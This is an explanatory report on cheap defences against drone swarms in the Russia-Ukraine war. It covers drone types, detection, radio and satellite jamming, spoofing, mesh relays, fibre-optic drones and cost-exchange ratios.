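# Cheap Defences Against Autonomous Drone Swarms: What Works, What Autonomy Defeats, and What Follows for Escalation and Human Control

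## What is a drone swarm, and what does it depend on?

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that pursue a common task, share information in flight and adjust to one another with little human control. Journalists and officials often use the word more loosely, for any large number of drones flying at once. The distinction matters to a defender because a coordinated group relies on links among its members that separate drones don't need.

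Cheap armed drones came into mass use after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones that year. Molloy reports in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, that by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million a year. Armed drones have been used elsewhere too, as in October 2023, when Iranian-backed militias sent two at an American airbase in western Iraq. US forces shot one down, but the other got through damaged and injured several soldiers. In *Countering the Swarm*, a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) treat that month as the start of a campaign of drone attacks on a scale American troops had not faced before. Defenders now use jammers, false navigation signals, nets, decoys, guns, interceptor drones, lasers and microwaves. How well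 each works depends a good deal on the type of drone.

### The main kinds of drone

An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it through its onboard camera, in most cases straight into the target. Ukrainian forces sort these drones by propeller diameter. CSIS, another Washington think tank, reports in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that seven inches was common in 2022 and that units have since moved towards nine or ten to carry heavier loads and fly farther. One soldier told Molloy that hitting an FPV drone with a rifle at 300 metres, when it is moving at 60 km/h, is nearly impossible. Most FPV attacks happen within ten kilometres of the pilot. Versions that unroll a thin fibre-optic cable behind them typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026,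 and some have since flown 40 to 50. FPV drones are the cheapest armed type, with basic models costing hundreds of dollars.

One-way attack drones are much larger and fly hundreds of kilometres before destroying themselves on the target. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. OSMP, an online catalogue of munitions, gives an estimated cost of $20,000 to $50,000 each. The early Shaheds have a propeller and fly at about 185 km/h, which is slow for an aircraft. Russia has since added jet engines. Rozouvan's *Ukraine's defence intelligence reveals Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 OWA UAV components* (2026) gives Ukrainian intelligence figures from May 2026 for the Geran-4, which is 3.5 metres long, reaches 500 km/h and carries a 50 or 90 kg warhead for up to 450 kilometres. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine reveals Russia's new Geran-5 jet drone capable of 600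 km/h* (2026), also citing Ukrainian intelligence, lists the larger Geran-5 at 850 kg, with a cruising speed of 450 to 600 km/h and a range of up to 950 kilometres. Mukhina's *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h* (2026) reports a lawmaker's statement that the newest jet model could reach 1,000 km/h.

Russia's use of jet drones grew quickly, from around 350 launches in June 2026 to 1,500 in July, by the count in *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). In August a Ukrainian air force spokesman said that jets made up as many as two-thirds of the drones in some strikes, though propeller models still outnumbered them overall (Rozouvan, 2026, *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages*).

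Interceptor drones destroy other drones in the air by ramming them or exploding beside them. Molloy estimates that they cost between $1,000 and $5,000. The Ukrainian P1-SUN costs about $3,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). It takes off vertically, then tips forward to fly with its bullet-shaped nose in front. DroneXL (2026), citing The Economist, puts its speed at around 350 km/h. Two other interceptors are slower: the US-backed Merops flies at over 280 km/h, according to Unmanned Airspace (2026), and the Zerov-8 at up to 326 km/h within a radius of 20 kilometres, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. All three can chase down a propeller-driven Shahed, but none can catch a Geran-4 from behind when it is flying at full speed.

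### Salvos and swarms

A hundred drones launched together along preset routes form a salvo. They come much closer to being a swarm if they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. Artem Veselov draws this distinction in Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) and adds a middle case, in which drones follow a synchronised plan without communicating. Such an attack may look like a swarm from the ground, but the drones' coordination was planned before take-off.

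By that test, the mass attacks of the war in Ukraine have been salvos. Russia sends hundreds of Shaheds at a time, varies their routes and altitudes, and mixes in decoys, some without warheads, to use up the defenders' time and ammunition. Veselov finds no public evidence that the Shaheds coordinate targets with one another or reorganise an attack in flight. Some Russian decoys may relay signals during raids, which is a step towards more capable systems.

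Ukraine's swarms have more real coordination but far fewer drones. Software from the company Swarmer lets a reconnaissance drone map the route and bomber drones determine their own order of attack, while people approve the strikes, according to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*. Early missions overloaded the drones' network. Veselov describes groups of three, eight or even twenty-five drones, well short of hundreds.

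Writers disagree about when a group of drones counts as a swarm. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked strategic bombers on their airfields with 117 FPV drones it had smuggled deep into Russia, in an operation it called Spiderweb. When a drone lost its signal, software trained on pictures of the aircraft took over the attack. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* places the threshold at this ability to find targets without continuous steering. Robert Tollast calls the strike "swarm-like" in the RUSI commentary *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, while Veselov says it was not a swarm at all. The narrower usage, which excludes Spiderweb, is better for judging defences. A drone that recognises a bomber by itself is harder to jam, but it behaves the same when neighbouring drones are lost.

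Tollast prefers to call today's technology "single operator, multi-platform" control, in which one person directs many machines. The idea predates the present war. In 2006, MIT researchers flew small groups of drones after weeks of planning, and in 2015 a team at the US Naval Postgraduate School controlled 50 drones from one ground station. The following year, an F-18 fighter released 100 small Perdix drones in a demonstration. Until about then, the obstacle was onboard computing power.

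### What a drone needs in order to succeed

Every defence works by taking away something the drone needs. The five needs are control, through a pilot's link or onboard software; a way to navigate; a view of the target; an intact airframe; and, in a mass attack, enough drones for some to get through. The table matches the main defences to these needs.

| What the drone needs | Defences that attack it | What makes those defences less effective |
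|---|---|---|
| Control: a radio link to a pilot, or onboard software | Jamming of the radio link | Fibre-optic cable; radios that change frequency; terminal guidance, in which software steers the last stretch |
| A way to navigate | Jamming of satellite signals; spoofing, which feeds the drone a false position | Motion sensors on board; matching the camera's view with stored pictures of the ground |
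| A view of the target | Camouflage, smoke, decoys, lasers that dazzle the camera | Heat cameras and other extra sensors; better recognition software |
| An intact airframe | Nets and cages, guns, missiles, interceptor drones, destructive lasers, microwaves | Speed, small size, low flight |
| Enough companions | Microwaves, which can hit many drones at once; guns and interceptors in large numbers; jamming of the links between drones | Larger attacks; cheap decoys among the armed drones |

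Autonomy mostly weakens defences that disrupt a drone's control and navigation. An autonomous drone depends more on a clear view of its target, because a program that recognises a tank by its shape has no human to correct it when the camera image is ambiguous. Autonomy does not make the airframe stronger, so a shotgun works as well on a self-guided drone as on a piloted one, provided the soldier sees the drone in time.

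### Detecting the drone

A defender detects a drone, tracks it, identifies it as hostile, tries to defeat it, and checks whether the attempt worked. Armies call this sequence a kill chain. Pettyjohn and Campbell write that detection is often the hardest step and that defenders usually have only minutes for the whole sequence.

Faster drones leave defenders less time to respond. If a defender first detects a drone 30 kilometres away, a Shahed at 185 km/h arrives in nearly ten minutes, a Geran-4 at 500 km/h in a little over three and a half, and a drone at 1,000 km/h in less than two.

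Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes. It works at night and in bad weather, follows many targets at once and gives positions accurate enough to guide a weapon. Molloy reports that interceptor drones lose most of their value without it, because operators struggle to find a distant target in darkness or fog. But radars are expensive, and their signals reveal their position. Air forces also built most of them to find fast, high-flying jets, so they easily lose a small, low-flying drone among the echoes from trees and buildings. Engineers can tune a radar for such targets. The radar that guides the American Coyote interceptor covers all directions and searches for "low, slow and small" objects, according to RUSI's *A Decade-Long Struggle to Thwart Iran’s Drones Carries Warnings for the UK*, though each Coyote costs $100,000.

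Microphones are cheap and emit nothing. Ukraine has fixed a large network of them to mobile phone towers to detect the Shahed by its distinctive engine noise and direct mobile gun crews towards it. Their range is short, other noise interferes with them, and the software needs a library of known sounds. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports a November 2026 warning from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that a silent final approach may let some jet drones past the acoustic sensors. Russian state media, relaying Ukrainian accounts, said the drone is silent because it shuts off its engine and coasts.

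Visible-light and thermal cameras are the best means of identifying drones, because an operator or a program can recognise the model. They need a clear line of sight and work less well in fog, rain and cloud. Identification is a serious problem in Ukraine, where both armies fly the same commercial models.

Radio detectors pick up the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot. Most soldiers on both sides carry a small one that warns of a drone nearby, and more sophisticated sets can also locate the drone and the pilot. These detectors cannot find a drone that transmits nothing. A Shahed on a preset route needs no pilot and may send no signals. A fibre-optic drone sends video and receives commands as light through a glass fibre, so it emits no radio signal. A drone that flies and aims by its own software can also operate without transmitting. Radar, microphones and cameras still work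 against all of these drones, because any drone reflects radar waves, makes noise and can be seen.

The members of a true swarm, unlike those of a silent salvo, have to exchange messages. If they do so by radio, defenders can try to detect and jam the signals.

No sensor is good enough alone, so Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend using them in sequence. A cheap microphone or radio detector gives the first warning, then a camera or radar turns to that part of the sky to confirm the target and track it accurately.

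### The ladder of autonomy

"Autonomous" covers a wide range of abilities. From least to most independent, the rungs are roughly these:

1. Remote piloting. A person steers throughout, by radio or cable.
2. Automatic flight. The drone follows a preset route to a fixed point, as a basic Shahed does.
3. Terminal guidance. A person chooses the target on the video screen, and software steers the last stretch.
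4. Independent navigation. The drone finds its way without satellite signals, for instance by comparing the ground below with stored pictures.
5. Autonomous target selection. The drone's own software finds and chooses what to strike.
6. Cooperative swarming. Several drones divide the work and revise the division as conditions change.

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Drones do not have to gain autonomous functions in a fixed order. A basic Shahed can fly for hours with nobody steering it but does not select targets, while a piloted FPV drone may have terminal guidance but be unable to navigate on its own.

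One person controlling several drones doesn't fit neatly into any one level of autonomy. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a cargo delivery system in which the operator marks an area on a map, software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the drones fly there without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between drones and takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Combat use has reached higher levels of autonomy. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use an autonomous guidance system (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*).

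### What "cheap" means

The price of a single shot is a poor guide to what a defence costs. Shots miss, and a laser that spends almost nothing per shot may need a very expensive machine behind it. The useful figure is the cost per drone stopped:

cost per drone stopped = (price of one shot ÷ chance that a shot succeeds) + (fixed costs ÷ number of drones stopped)

Fixed costs include radars, launchers, vehicles and training. The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack divided by what the attacker spent on it. A ratio below 1 means the defender spends less than the attacker.

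Molloy uses a figure of $35,000 for a Shahed drone. A Patriot missile costs more than $3 million, according to the online journal Just Security, which is about 86 times as much before any fixed costs. A Sting interceptor drone costs about $2,500, so if half of them hit, each success uses $5,000 worth of interceptors. If the radar and other equipment cost $1 million and the unit stops 200 drones, the total cost is $10,000 per drone stopped, or about 0.3 times the price of a Shahed. If the unit stops only 20 before the equipment is lost or out of date, the total rises to $55,000 per drone stopped, or about 1.6 times the price of a Shahed, even though the interceptors cost the same.

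The ratio of missile cost to drone cost leaves out the value of what the drone would have hit. A missile that costs many times as much as the drone can still be worth buying if it saves a ship. The ratio also doesn't show whether the defender can buy more missiles at any price. According to Just Security, Lockheed Martin made roughly 600 of the most advanced Patriot interceptors in 2025, and Ukraine fired about 700 in four months of the following winter.

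## How does jamming the radio link stop a drone, and how do drones escape it?

A jammer is a radio transmitter that floods the frequencies a drone uses. It works when the drone's receiver can no longer pick out the pilot's commands from the interference. Because a jammer fires no ammunition, it can't run short as Patriot batteries do. Pettyjohn and Campbell count jamming among the most effective defences against commercial drones, because most of these drones are still flown by a pilot over a radio link.

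A jammer can either overpower the pilot's signal or imitate it. In Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), an officer of Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, call sign "Secret", compares the first method to drowning out a song with a bigger speaker, and the second to playing another rapper at the same speed so that the listener can't separate the two voices. Imitation can work with less power, but the crew must first learn what the pilot's signal looks like.

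### Power and distance

What matters is how strong the two signals are when they arrive at the drone. In free space a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it has travelled, so at the drone's receiver:

jammer-to-signal ratio = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Both distances are measured from the drone. The powers include antenna gain, a measure of how strongly each antenna concentrates its energy towards the drone. The link fails once the ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the radio's design.

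Suppose the jammer and the operator transmit with equal power, the operator is 8 km from the drone, and the radio fails when the jamming is ten times as strong as the pilot's signal. The jammer then breaks the link within about 2.5 km, because 8 ÷ 2.5 is roughly 3.2, and 3.2 squared is about 10. If the radio tolerates 100 times more interference, the jammer breaks the link only within about 0.25 km. An FPV drone flying at 60 km/h covers 2.5 km in two and a half minutes and 0.25 km in 15 seconds. With 15 seconds left, the pilot has probably lined up on the target, and the drone may still hit a stationary vehicle after losing its link.

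The pilot's position matters as much as the jammer's power. With the less tolerant radio, a jammer that reaches 2.5 km when the pilot is 8 km away reaches about 5 km when the pilot is 16 km away, but only about 600 metres when the pilot is 2 km away. If the pilot stays put, doubling the jammer's reach takes four times the power. A pilot can therefore counter jamming by using a radio that tolerates more of it, or by putting a transmitter closer to the drone.

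The drone also sends video back to the pilot, and losing that video is nearly as bad for the pilot as losing control. The video receiver sits beside the pilot, so when the drone is close to a jammer at the target, the drone and the jammer are about equally far from the receiver. To disrupt the video, the jammer then needs roughly ten times the power of the drone's small video transmitter. Hills and buildings complicate all these calculations because they can block the jammer's signal, the pilot's or both.

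### When the link drops

Pettyjohn and Campbell write that a jammed drone typically returns to its home station or falls out of the sky. According to Laichter and Moroziuk, others fly on, and some turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. Secret's crews exploit this last response. A drone turns back when they jam it and comes forward again when they stop, so by switching the jamming on and off they can keep it circling until it runs out of fuel. The same unit also sends drones false commands.

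Tricks like these depend on the drone's programming, which the manufacturer can change. "Any advantage you get is temporary," the electronic warfare analyst Thomas Withington told the two reporters.

A jammer can also affect drones that fly around it. Secret showed the reporters maps of Russian flight paths before and after the unit set up its equipment, and the later paths avoided the position. A detour uses fuel, which shortens a drone's effective range. It also moves the danger to civilians or soldiers along the new route, unless another defence covers that route.

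### How many FPV drones get through

In the best-known early estimate, from May 2023, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI put Ukraine's losses at about 10,000 drones of all kinds a month and pointed to Russian electronic warfare as a main reason. Many of those were small camera drones, so the number doesn't give a failure rate for FPV drones. A Russian counter-drone unit near Bakhmut claimed that 90% of Ukrainian FPV drones never reached their targets, according to the EurAsian Times' *90% Ukrainian FVP Drones ‘Fall Prey’ To Russian EW Attacks*, which cites the Russian newspaper Izvestia. The unit was describing its own success, but it also gave distance and terrain as causes.

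In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units were hitting their targets 30% to 50% of the time, that the rate for new pilots could be as low as 10%, and that jamming was the main problem. The story, published in The Christian Science Monitor as *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, adds that jammers once reserved for the most valuable equipment had become common in trenches and on ordinary vehicles. The Reset's *Drone Wars* gives a later estimate that, because of jamming, only around 30% of Ukrainian drones get through Russian defences, but it doesn't say which types of drone this covers.

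Low hit rates matter less when the weapon is cheap. A radio-controlled FPV drone can cost as little as $350, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*. At a 10% hit rate, each hit takes ten drones, or $3,500. At 30% to 50%, each hit costs about $700 to $1,200. Jamming on the 2024 scale therefore made FPV attacks several times more expensive, but they were still inexpensive by the standards of artillery or missiles. Pilots also had to spend more time under fire.

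Nobody has published a comparable hit rate for 2026, and the newest figures leave out failures. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said in September that drones account for 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). In November the National Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, wrote in Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* ("Three minutes per target", 2026) that the frequency of hits by the Guard's drones had doubled during the year and that of destroyed targets had more than quadrupled. A force that flies twice as many drones will score about twice as many hits at an unchanged hit rate, so we can't tell from Pivnenko's figures whether jamming has become less effective, only that it hasn't stopped the Guard's drones. The Guard has also moved most of its fleet to fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed.

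### Changing frequencies

Many military radios hop, which means the transmitter and receiver switch together through many channels in an order the enemy doesn't know. A jammer that can't predict the next channel has to spread its power over all of them. With 100 channels, each gets a hundredth of the power, which is one way a radio can get the hundredfold tolerance in the example above. Pettyjohn and Campbell list hopping as a reliable defence against link jamming.

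A simpler escape is to move to a frequency that the other side's jammers don't cover. In Kaushal and Cranny-Evans' *The Evolution of Russia’s Precision Strike* (2026), a RUSI study, a Ukrainian soldier describes how Russia did this near Pokrovsk in 2024. It brought hundreds of drone operators into the area with drones on a new frequency and attacked a weaker unit. Several villages fell before the Ukrainians adapted. A Ukrainian drone trainer interviewed by Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, described an intense contest over frequencies, in which pilots look for momentary gaps.

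The pilot can also transmit with more power. Quadrupling the power halves the jammer's reach, but a stronger signal is easier to locate. Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, finds high-power drone antennas through electronic reconnaissance, which Kaushal and Cranny-Evans think is probably essential to finding camouflaged crews. They cite a report that Rubicon destroyed 70% of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade.

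### Mesh networks and the loss of Starlink

Until early February 2026, Russia had a better way than any of these to keep long-range drones connected despite jamming. It controlled some of its Gerans through smuggled and stolen terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX. The military analyst Rob Lee told The Kyiv Independent that the service was cheap, very fast and almost impossible to jam. SpaceX then blocked the unauthorised terminals, and Lee called the result game changing.

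Ukrainian jammers hadn't been able to break that link, but its owner could switch it off. Ukraine faces the same risk. IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that Starlink outages have repeatedly disrupted Ukraine's own drone units. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) describes how restrictions on American satellite services in October showed how heavily Ukraine relies on them.

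Russia's replacement was the mesh network, in which radios on drones and ground stations pass signals along for one another. Russia was already using mesh networks before the cut-off. Euromaidan Press' *Russian drones build self-healing relay chains using Chinese tech* (2025) describes Russian operators using them to hunt Ukrainian trains, and reports that control survived even when defenders shot down 80% of the drones. The technology spread quickly after the February cut-off, and by 21 February Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Drone warfare in Ukraine*, judged it even harder to counter than what it replaced.

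The chain begins at ground stations near the front or along the borders of Russia and Belarus, and each drone relays the signal farther. Michael Bohnert, a researcher at RAND, compares it to several bucket brigades working side by side, each able to pass water to the others (Moroziuk, 2026, *'Very difficult to defeat'*). Because the signal has many possible routes, losing one relay doesn't cut the link.

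Relays also shorten a jammer's reach. Suppose a pilot 100 km from the target had a direct radio link to the drone, if one worked at that distance. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, a jammer of equal power would break the link within about 32 km of the drone. With a relay 3 km from the drone, the jammer's reach falls to a little under 1 km.

On 29 September 2026 Russian forces released footage of a strike on the Inkom business centre in Kyiv, in which the attacking drone kept its link and sent video despite the jammers deployed across the city. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defence technology, said publicly that a Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled almost three kilometres up, relaying the signal and filming. He said no secret satellites or agents were involved.

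The strikes of early October are harder to explain. Drones damaged the supports of Kyiv's Southern Bridge on the night of 1–2 October, closing it, and hit the Northern Bridge on 3 October. Beskrestnov suggested that Russia might have hidden relays inside the city (*Hidden repeaters may enable online Shahed guidance over Kyiv*, NV, 2026). *INSIDE THE RADIO RELAYS GUIDING RUSSIAN DRONES OVER KYIV* (Midgard OSINT Review, 2026) finds the idea credible but the public evidence thin. It notes that one version of the Geran-4 has a camera seeker that can finish an attack by itself once an operator has marked the target, and that no outsider has established whether Russia used that version. The Inkom strike is therefore clearer evidence of what mesh networks can do against a heavily jammed city.

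Their range is better documented. The Kyiv think tank KI Insights estimates that Russian operators can now steer attack drones and receive their video at about 150 to 175 km, roughly double the distance of a year earlier, according to dev.ua's summary, *Russia has increased the control range of drones to 175 km*. On 17 July a Russian unit piloted a Geran into a gas condensate plant in Poltava region, some 125 km from territory Russia controls. Beskrestnov had warned in April that the guided drones could reach Kyiv, Poltava, Dnipro, Kryvyi Rih, Odesa and Mykolaiv, according to NV's *Ukraine warns of Russian drones using relay networks for long-range attacks*.

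Smaller drones use relays too. In October 2025, ISW cited reports of heavy Ukrainian multicopters that carry FPV drones towards their targets and also relay the radio link. It described a Russian design, the RD-8, which reportedly carries two FPV drones and can use radio, Starlink or mobile phone networks at up to 150 km.

Mesh networks are still a poorer tool than the Starlink access Russia lost. The modems cost $2,000 to $12,000 each, against a little over $400 for a cheap Starlink terminal, and most military mesh systems become much less effective somewhere beyond 100 to 200 km (Herts 2026, *Дрони стають мережею*, a shortened Ukrainian version of the KI Insights study). Adding a modem turns a Molniya, a simple plywood drone that costs about $800 to $1,200, into a relay costing $4,000 to $5,000. Each extra hop also delays the video. KI Insights concludes that long chains suit fixed targets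 such as fuel depots better than fast-moving ones, although IntelliNews reports that Russia is adapting mesh-equipped drones to hit moving targets too.

Jamming the network itself is possible but hard, because jamming a few of the drones isn't enough, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force*. According to Herts, Ukrainian electronic warfare can't reliably do it at present. But the relays are aircraft, so guns and interceptors can shoot at one that has to circle near the target. Russia also relies on a Chinese company, Shenzhen Xingkai Technology, for its modems, so Tatarigami, the founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight, wants sanctions on the whole supply chain.

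### Fibre-optic drones

A fibre-optic drone has no radio link to jam, and a person stays in control of it until impact.

In the spring of 2025, fibre-optic drones from Russia's Rubicon unit damaged or destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian trucks and other vehicles in Kursk region within a few weeks, according to Euromaidan Press. Short of supplies and in danger of being cut off, the Ukrainians withdrew. Jamming had helped protect their supply roads from radio-controlled drones, but against fibre-optic drones they had to rely on shooting, armour, nets and attacks on the pilots.

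Both sides have since bought a lot of fibre-optic cable. Tatarigami puts the fibre-optic share of Russian FPV drones at 60% in some key sectors. In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that the share in Ukraine's National Guard had risen from about a fifth to 70%. That spring, The Kyiv Independent had still described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. The Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so the share may differ in the rest.

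Euromaidan Press gives a higher share than Tatarigami, saying that most Russian FPV drones now use fibre. Its import figures make that doubtful. It reports that China shipped Russia 328,000 miles (about 528,000 km) of optical fibre in August 2025, enough for some 26,000 drones at 20 km each. By the same account, Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day, or 300,000 a month. Unless supplies have since grown several times over, fibre drones must be concentrated in the sectors that matter most to Russia.

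Price is one reason to concentrate fibre-optic drones. The Kyiv Independent reported in May 2026 that a 50 km spool had gone from about $300 to about $2,500. Safronov (2026), in *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long*, gives a similar manufacturer's price from the autumn of 300 yuan per kilometre, or about $2,260 for 50 km. A $350 drone with $2,500 of cable costs about eight times as much as the radio version. To match the radio drone on cost per hit, it would need to hit eight times as often, which is possible only where radio drones succeed about one time in eight or less. At the old price, it needed to hit not quite twice as often. Shorter spools narrow the gap, and the comparison doesn't apply to targets that radio drones can't reach at all. Still, these prices suggest that cable makes most sense where jamming is heaviest, and that effective jamming also forces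 the attacker to spend more.

The cable can also snag on vegetation and other obstacles. Pettyjohn and Campbell thought in 2025 that this and its short range made it useful in only a limited number of circumstances, but their judgement about range soon became outdated. Tom's Hardware's *Russia has reportedly improved the range of its jam-proof optical drones* covered Russian claims of 65 km spools, and by this autumn Jiangxi Guangbo, the company in Safronov's report, was selling reels of 70, 80 and 100 km in Russia. These sales don't prove that a drone has flown that far in combat. A larger spool also makes the drone heavier, which can make it slower and less agile and leave less room for explosives.

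Russia can't easily make the fibre itself. Ukrainian drones struck its only fibre factory, in Saransk, in 2025, and the authorities have postponed a domestic-fibre requirement by at least two years. Ukraine also buys most of its cable from China, often from the same suppliers, so export controls aimed at Russia could reduce the supply for the Guard's new fleet.

### What jamming costs the defender

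Like a radar, a jammer reveals its position whenever it transmits. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans list electronic warfare equipment among Rubicon's most important targets, alongside drone crews and the small radars that detect drones. When the Ukrainians pull their jammers back to save them, the jammers cover less ground in front of the trenches. A jammer with a range of 2.5 km, placed 2 km behind a trench, covers only half a kilometre beyond it.

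Defenders need more jammers when drones have better radios. If a jammer's reach falls from 2.5 km to 0.25 km, covering the same area takes about 100 times as many. This is part of why jammers have spread to individual trucks and trenches, where each one protects little more than the people next to it. Jammers also need constant attention. Secret's soldiers have to identify unfamiliar signals, try out countermeasures and share what works with other units, and Secret says the results depend on access to the right technology.

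The drawback of jamming that is hardest to avoid is interference with the defender's own drones. Both armies fly the same commercial models, so a jammer that blocks an enemy pilot may also block a friendly one nearby. Pettyjohn and Campbell note that soldiers like radio detectors partly because they don't interfere with friendly operations. For an army that makes 95% of its strikes with drones, switching on a jammer can mean giving up some of its own attacks. A unit that flies mostly fibre-optic drones avoids this problem, because its jammers can't cut off its own pilots. The Guard's switch to fibre-optic cable should therefore make its jammers easier to use, though they will do little good where the Russians opposite have made the same switch.

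## What do satellite jamming and false signals do to drones?

A one-way attack drone on a preset route has no link to a pilot that a defender could break, but it still has to track its position. Most long-range drones do this with satellite navigation, using the American GPS or Russia's GLONASS. The receiver times the signals from at least four satellites, turns each delay into a distance and calculates the one position that fits all the distances. A defender can drown out those signals or replace them with false ones.

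### Why satellite signals are easy to drown out

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, and their signals are weaker than the receiver's own background noise when they reach the ground. The receiver can detect these signals only because it searches for a known pattern.

The formula for jamming a pilot's link also applies here, with the satellite in the pilot's place. Suppose the satellite's antenna concentrates its signal enough to match a 500-watt transmitter, and a 10-watt jammer sits 20 km from the drone. The jammer has a fiftieth of the power but is 1,000 times closer, which strengthens its signal a millionfold relative to the satellite's. The jamming signal therefore reaches the drone about 20,000 times as strong as the satellite's, which is usually more than a simple civilian receiver can tolerate. The satellite can't be moved closer to overcome the jamming, whereas a pilot can move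 closer to the drone or send up a relay.

Hills and the curve of the Earth limit the jammer's reach by blocking its signal to low-flying drones. A drone's navigation antenna also faces the sky, so it picks up less of any signal sent from the ground.

### How a drone flies on without satellites

Nearly all long-range drones also carry inertial sensors. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns. Starting from the last known position, the flight software adds up the accelerations to get a speed and a direction, then adds up the speeds to get a position. This method needs no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but every small measuring error stays in the sum. If an accelerometer is off by a constant amount b, the position is off by ½ × b × t² after a time t, so doubling the time quadruples the error.

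Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones* puts the drift of Russian weapons at around 2,000 metres per 100 km, a distance a propeller-driven Shahed takes about 32 minutes to fly. Either a constant accelerometer error of about a ten-thousandth of gravity or a heading error of a little over one degree would produce such a drift, though real drift mixes both. Over only the last 20 km, the accelerometer error would put the drone about 80 metres off and the heading error about 400 metres, because the two grow differently.

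Jamming only around the target may therefore not throw a drone far enough off course to save a large building. A deep, unbroken belt of jammers along the approach works better, because a drone that briefly regains the satellite signal can reset its error to a few metres. Jet drones make this harder because they have less time to drift. A Geran-4 at 500 km/h covers 100 km in 12 minutes, and the same accelerometer error would put it only about 270 metres off.

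### Giving the drone a false position

When jamming stops a drone's satellite receiver from giving a position, the software falls back on the inertial sensors. False signals make the receiver keep giving positions that are wrong.

The defender transmits imitation satellite signals strong enough that the drone's receiver follows them instead of the real ones, then changes their timing. A radio signal travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so tiny delays shift the calculated position by kilometres. If the false signals place a drone 5 km north of its route, the autopilot steers it 5 km south of the route, and from then on the drone reports that it is on course.

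Software can catch false signals by comparing the satellite position with the one calculated from the drone's inertial sensors, since no drone can move 50 km in a second. Encrypted military signals are much harder to imitate than civilian ones, though a jammer can still drown them out.

Ukraine's best-known spoofing system is Pokrova. Terzi and Khomovska (2026), writing for the Snake Island Institute in Kyiv, describe it as a large network that feeds false coordinates to Shaheds and some cruise missiles rather than filling the spectrum with noise. During an attack on 5 September 2024, some drones lost track of their location and others left Ukrainian-controlled airspace towards Russia or Belarus. A newer system, Lima, combines jamming with spoofing. A commander of the Night Watch unit, call sign "Alchemist", told Kyiv Post that Lima can shift a weapon's coordinates by several kilometres so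 that the weapon lands in a field.

### Giving the drone a false command

Spoofing can also imitate the pilot's signals instead of the satellites'. "Secret", an officer in the 112th Territorial Defence Brigade, told Laichter and Moroziuk that the unit sent drones an ordinary command to reconnect to their operator. A drone that received it dropped its connection to the real controller, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. This worked only for a time. Secret didn't say why it stopped working, but one way to prevent it is to make the drone check each command for a hidden code.

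### How many drones does it stop?

Ukraine's Air Force used to publish a separate figure for "locationally lost" long-range drones, which neither hit anything nor were shot down. In Obozrevatel's *Locationally lost drone* (2024), Air Force spokesman Ilia Yevlash said such drones might have been lost because of poor quality, electronic warfare or an empty fuel tank.

The share of drones recorded as "lost" grew quickly in late 2024. Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* cites Institute for the Study of War figures showing that 23 of 105 drones were lost on 2 October and 50 of 110 on the night of 1–2 December. The headline attributes all of these losses to electronic warfare, which goes further than Yevlash did.

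In February 2025, Ukrainform's *Ukrainian forces down 138 Russian drones, 119 disappear from radar* reported 138 drones shot down in a single night and another 119 that vanished from radar without doing damage. It described those 119 as decoys, which often carry no warhead and have the cheapest navigation equipment, so they would go astray more often than other drones even without jamming. Sending an unarmed decoy off course saves the defenders a shot but doesn't prevent any damage.

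A drone counts as lost in this figure if it disappears from radar, no crew claims it and no damage is reported. Until this year, the tracking had gaps. Pavlo Yelizarov, the Air Force's deputy commander, said in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026) that a drone could drop out of the statistics if it flew through a region without hitting it, and that regional crews would think "thank God, no one will blame us in the morning." The Air Force now counts how many drones enter and leave each region, so figures from before and after the change aren't strictly comparable.

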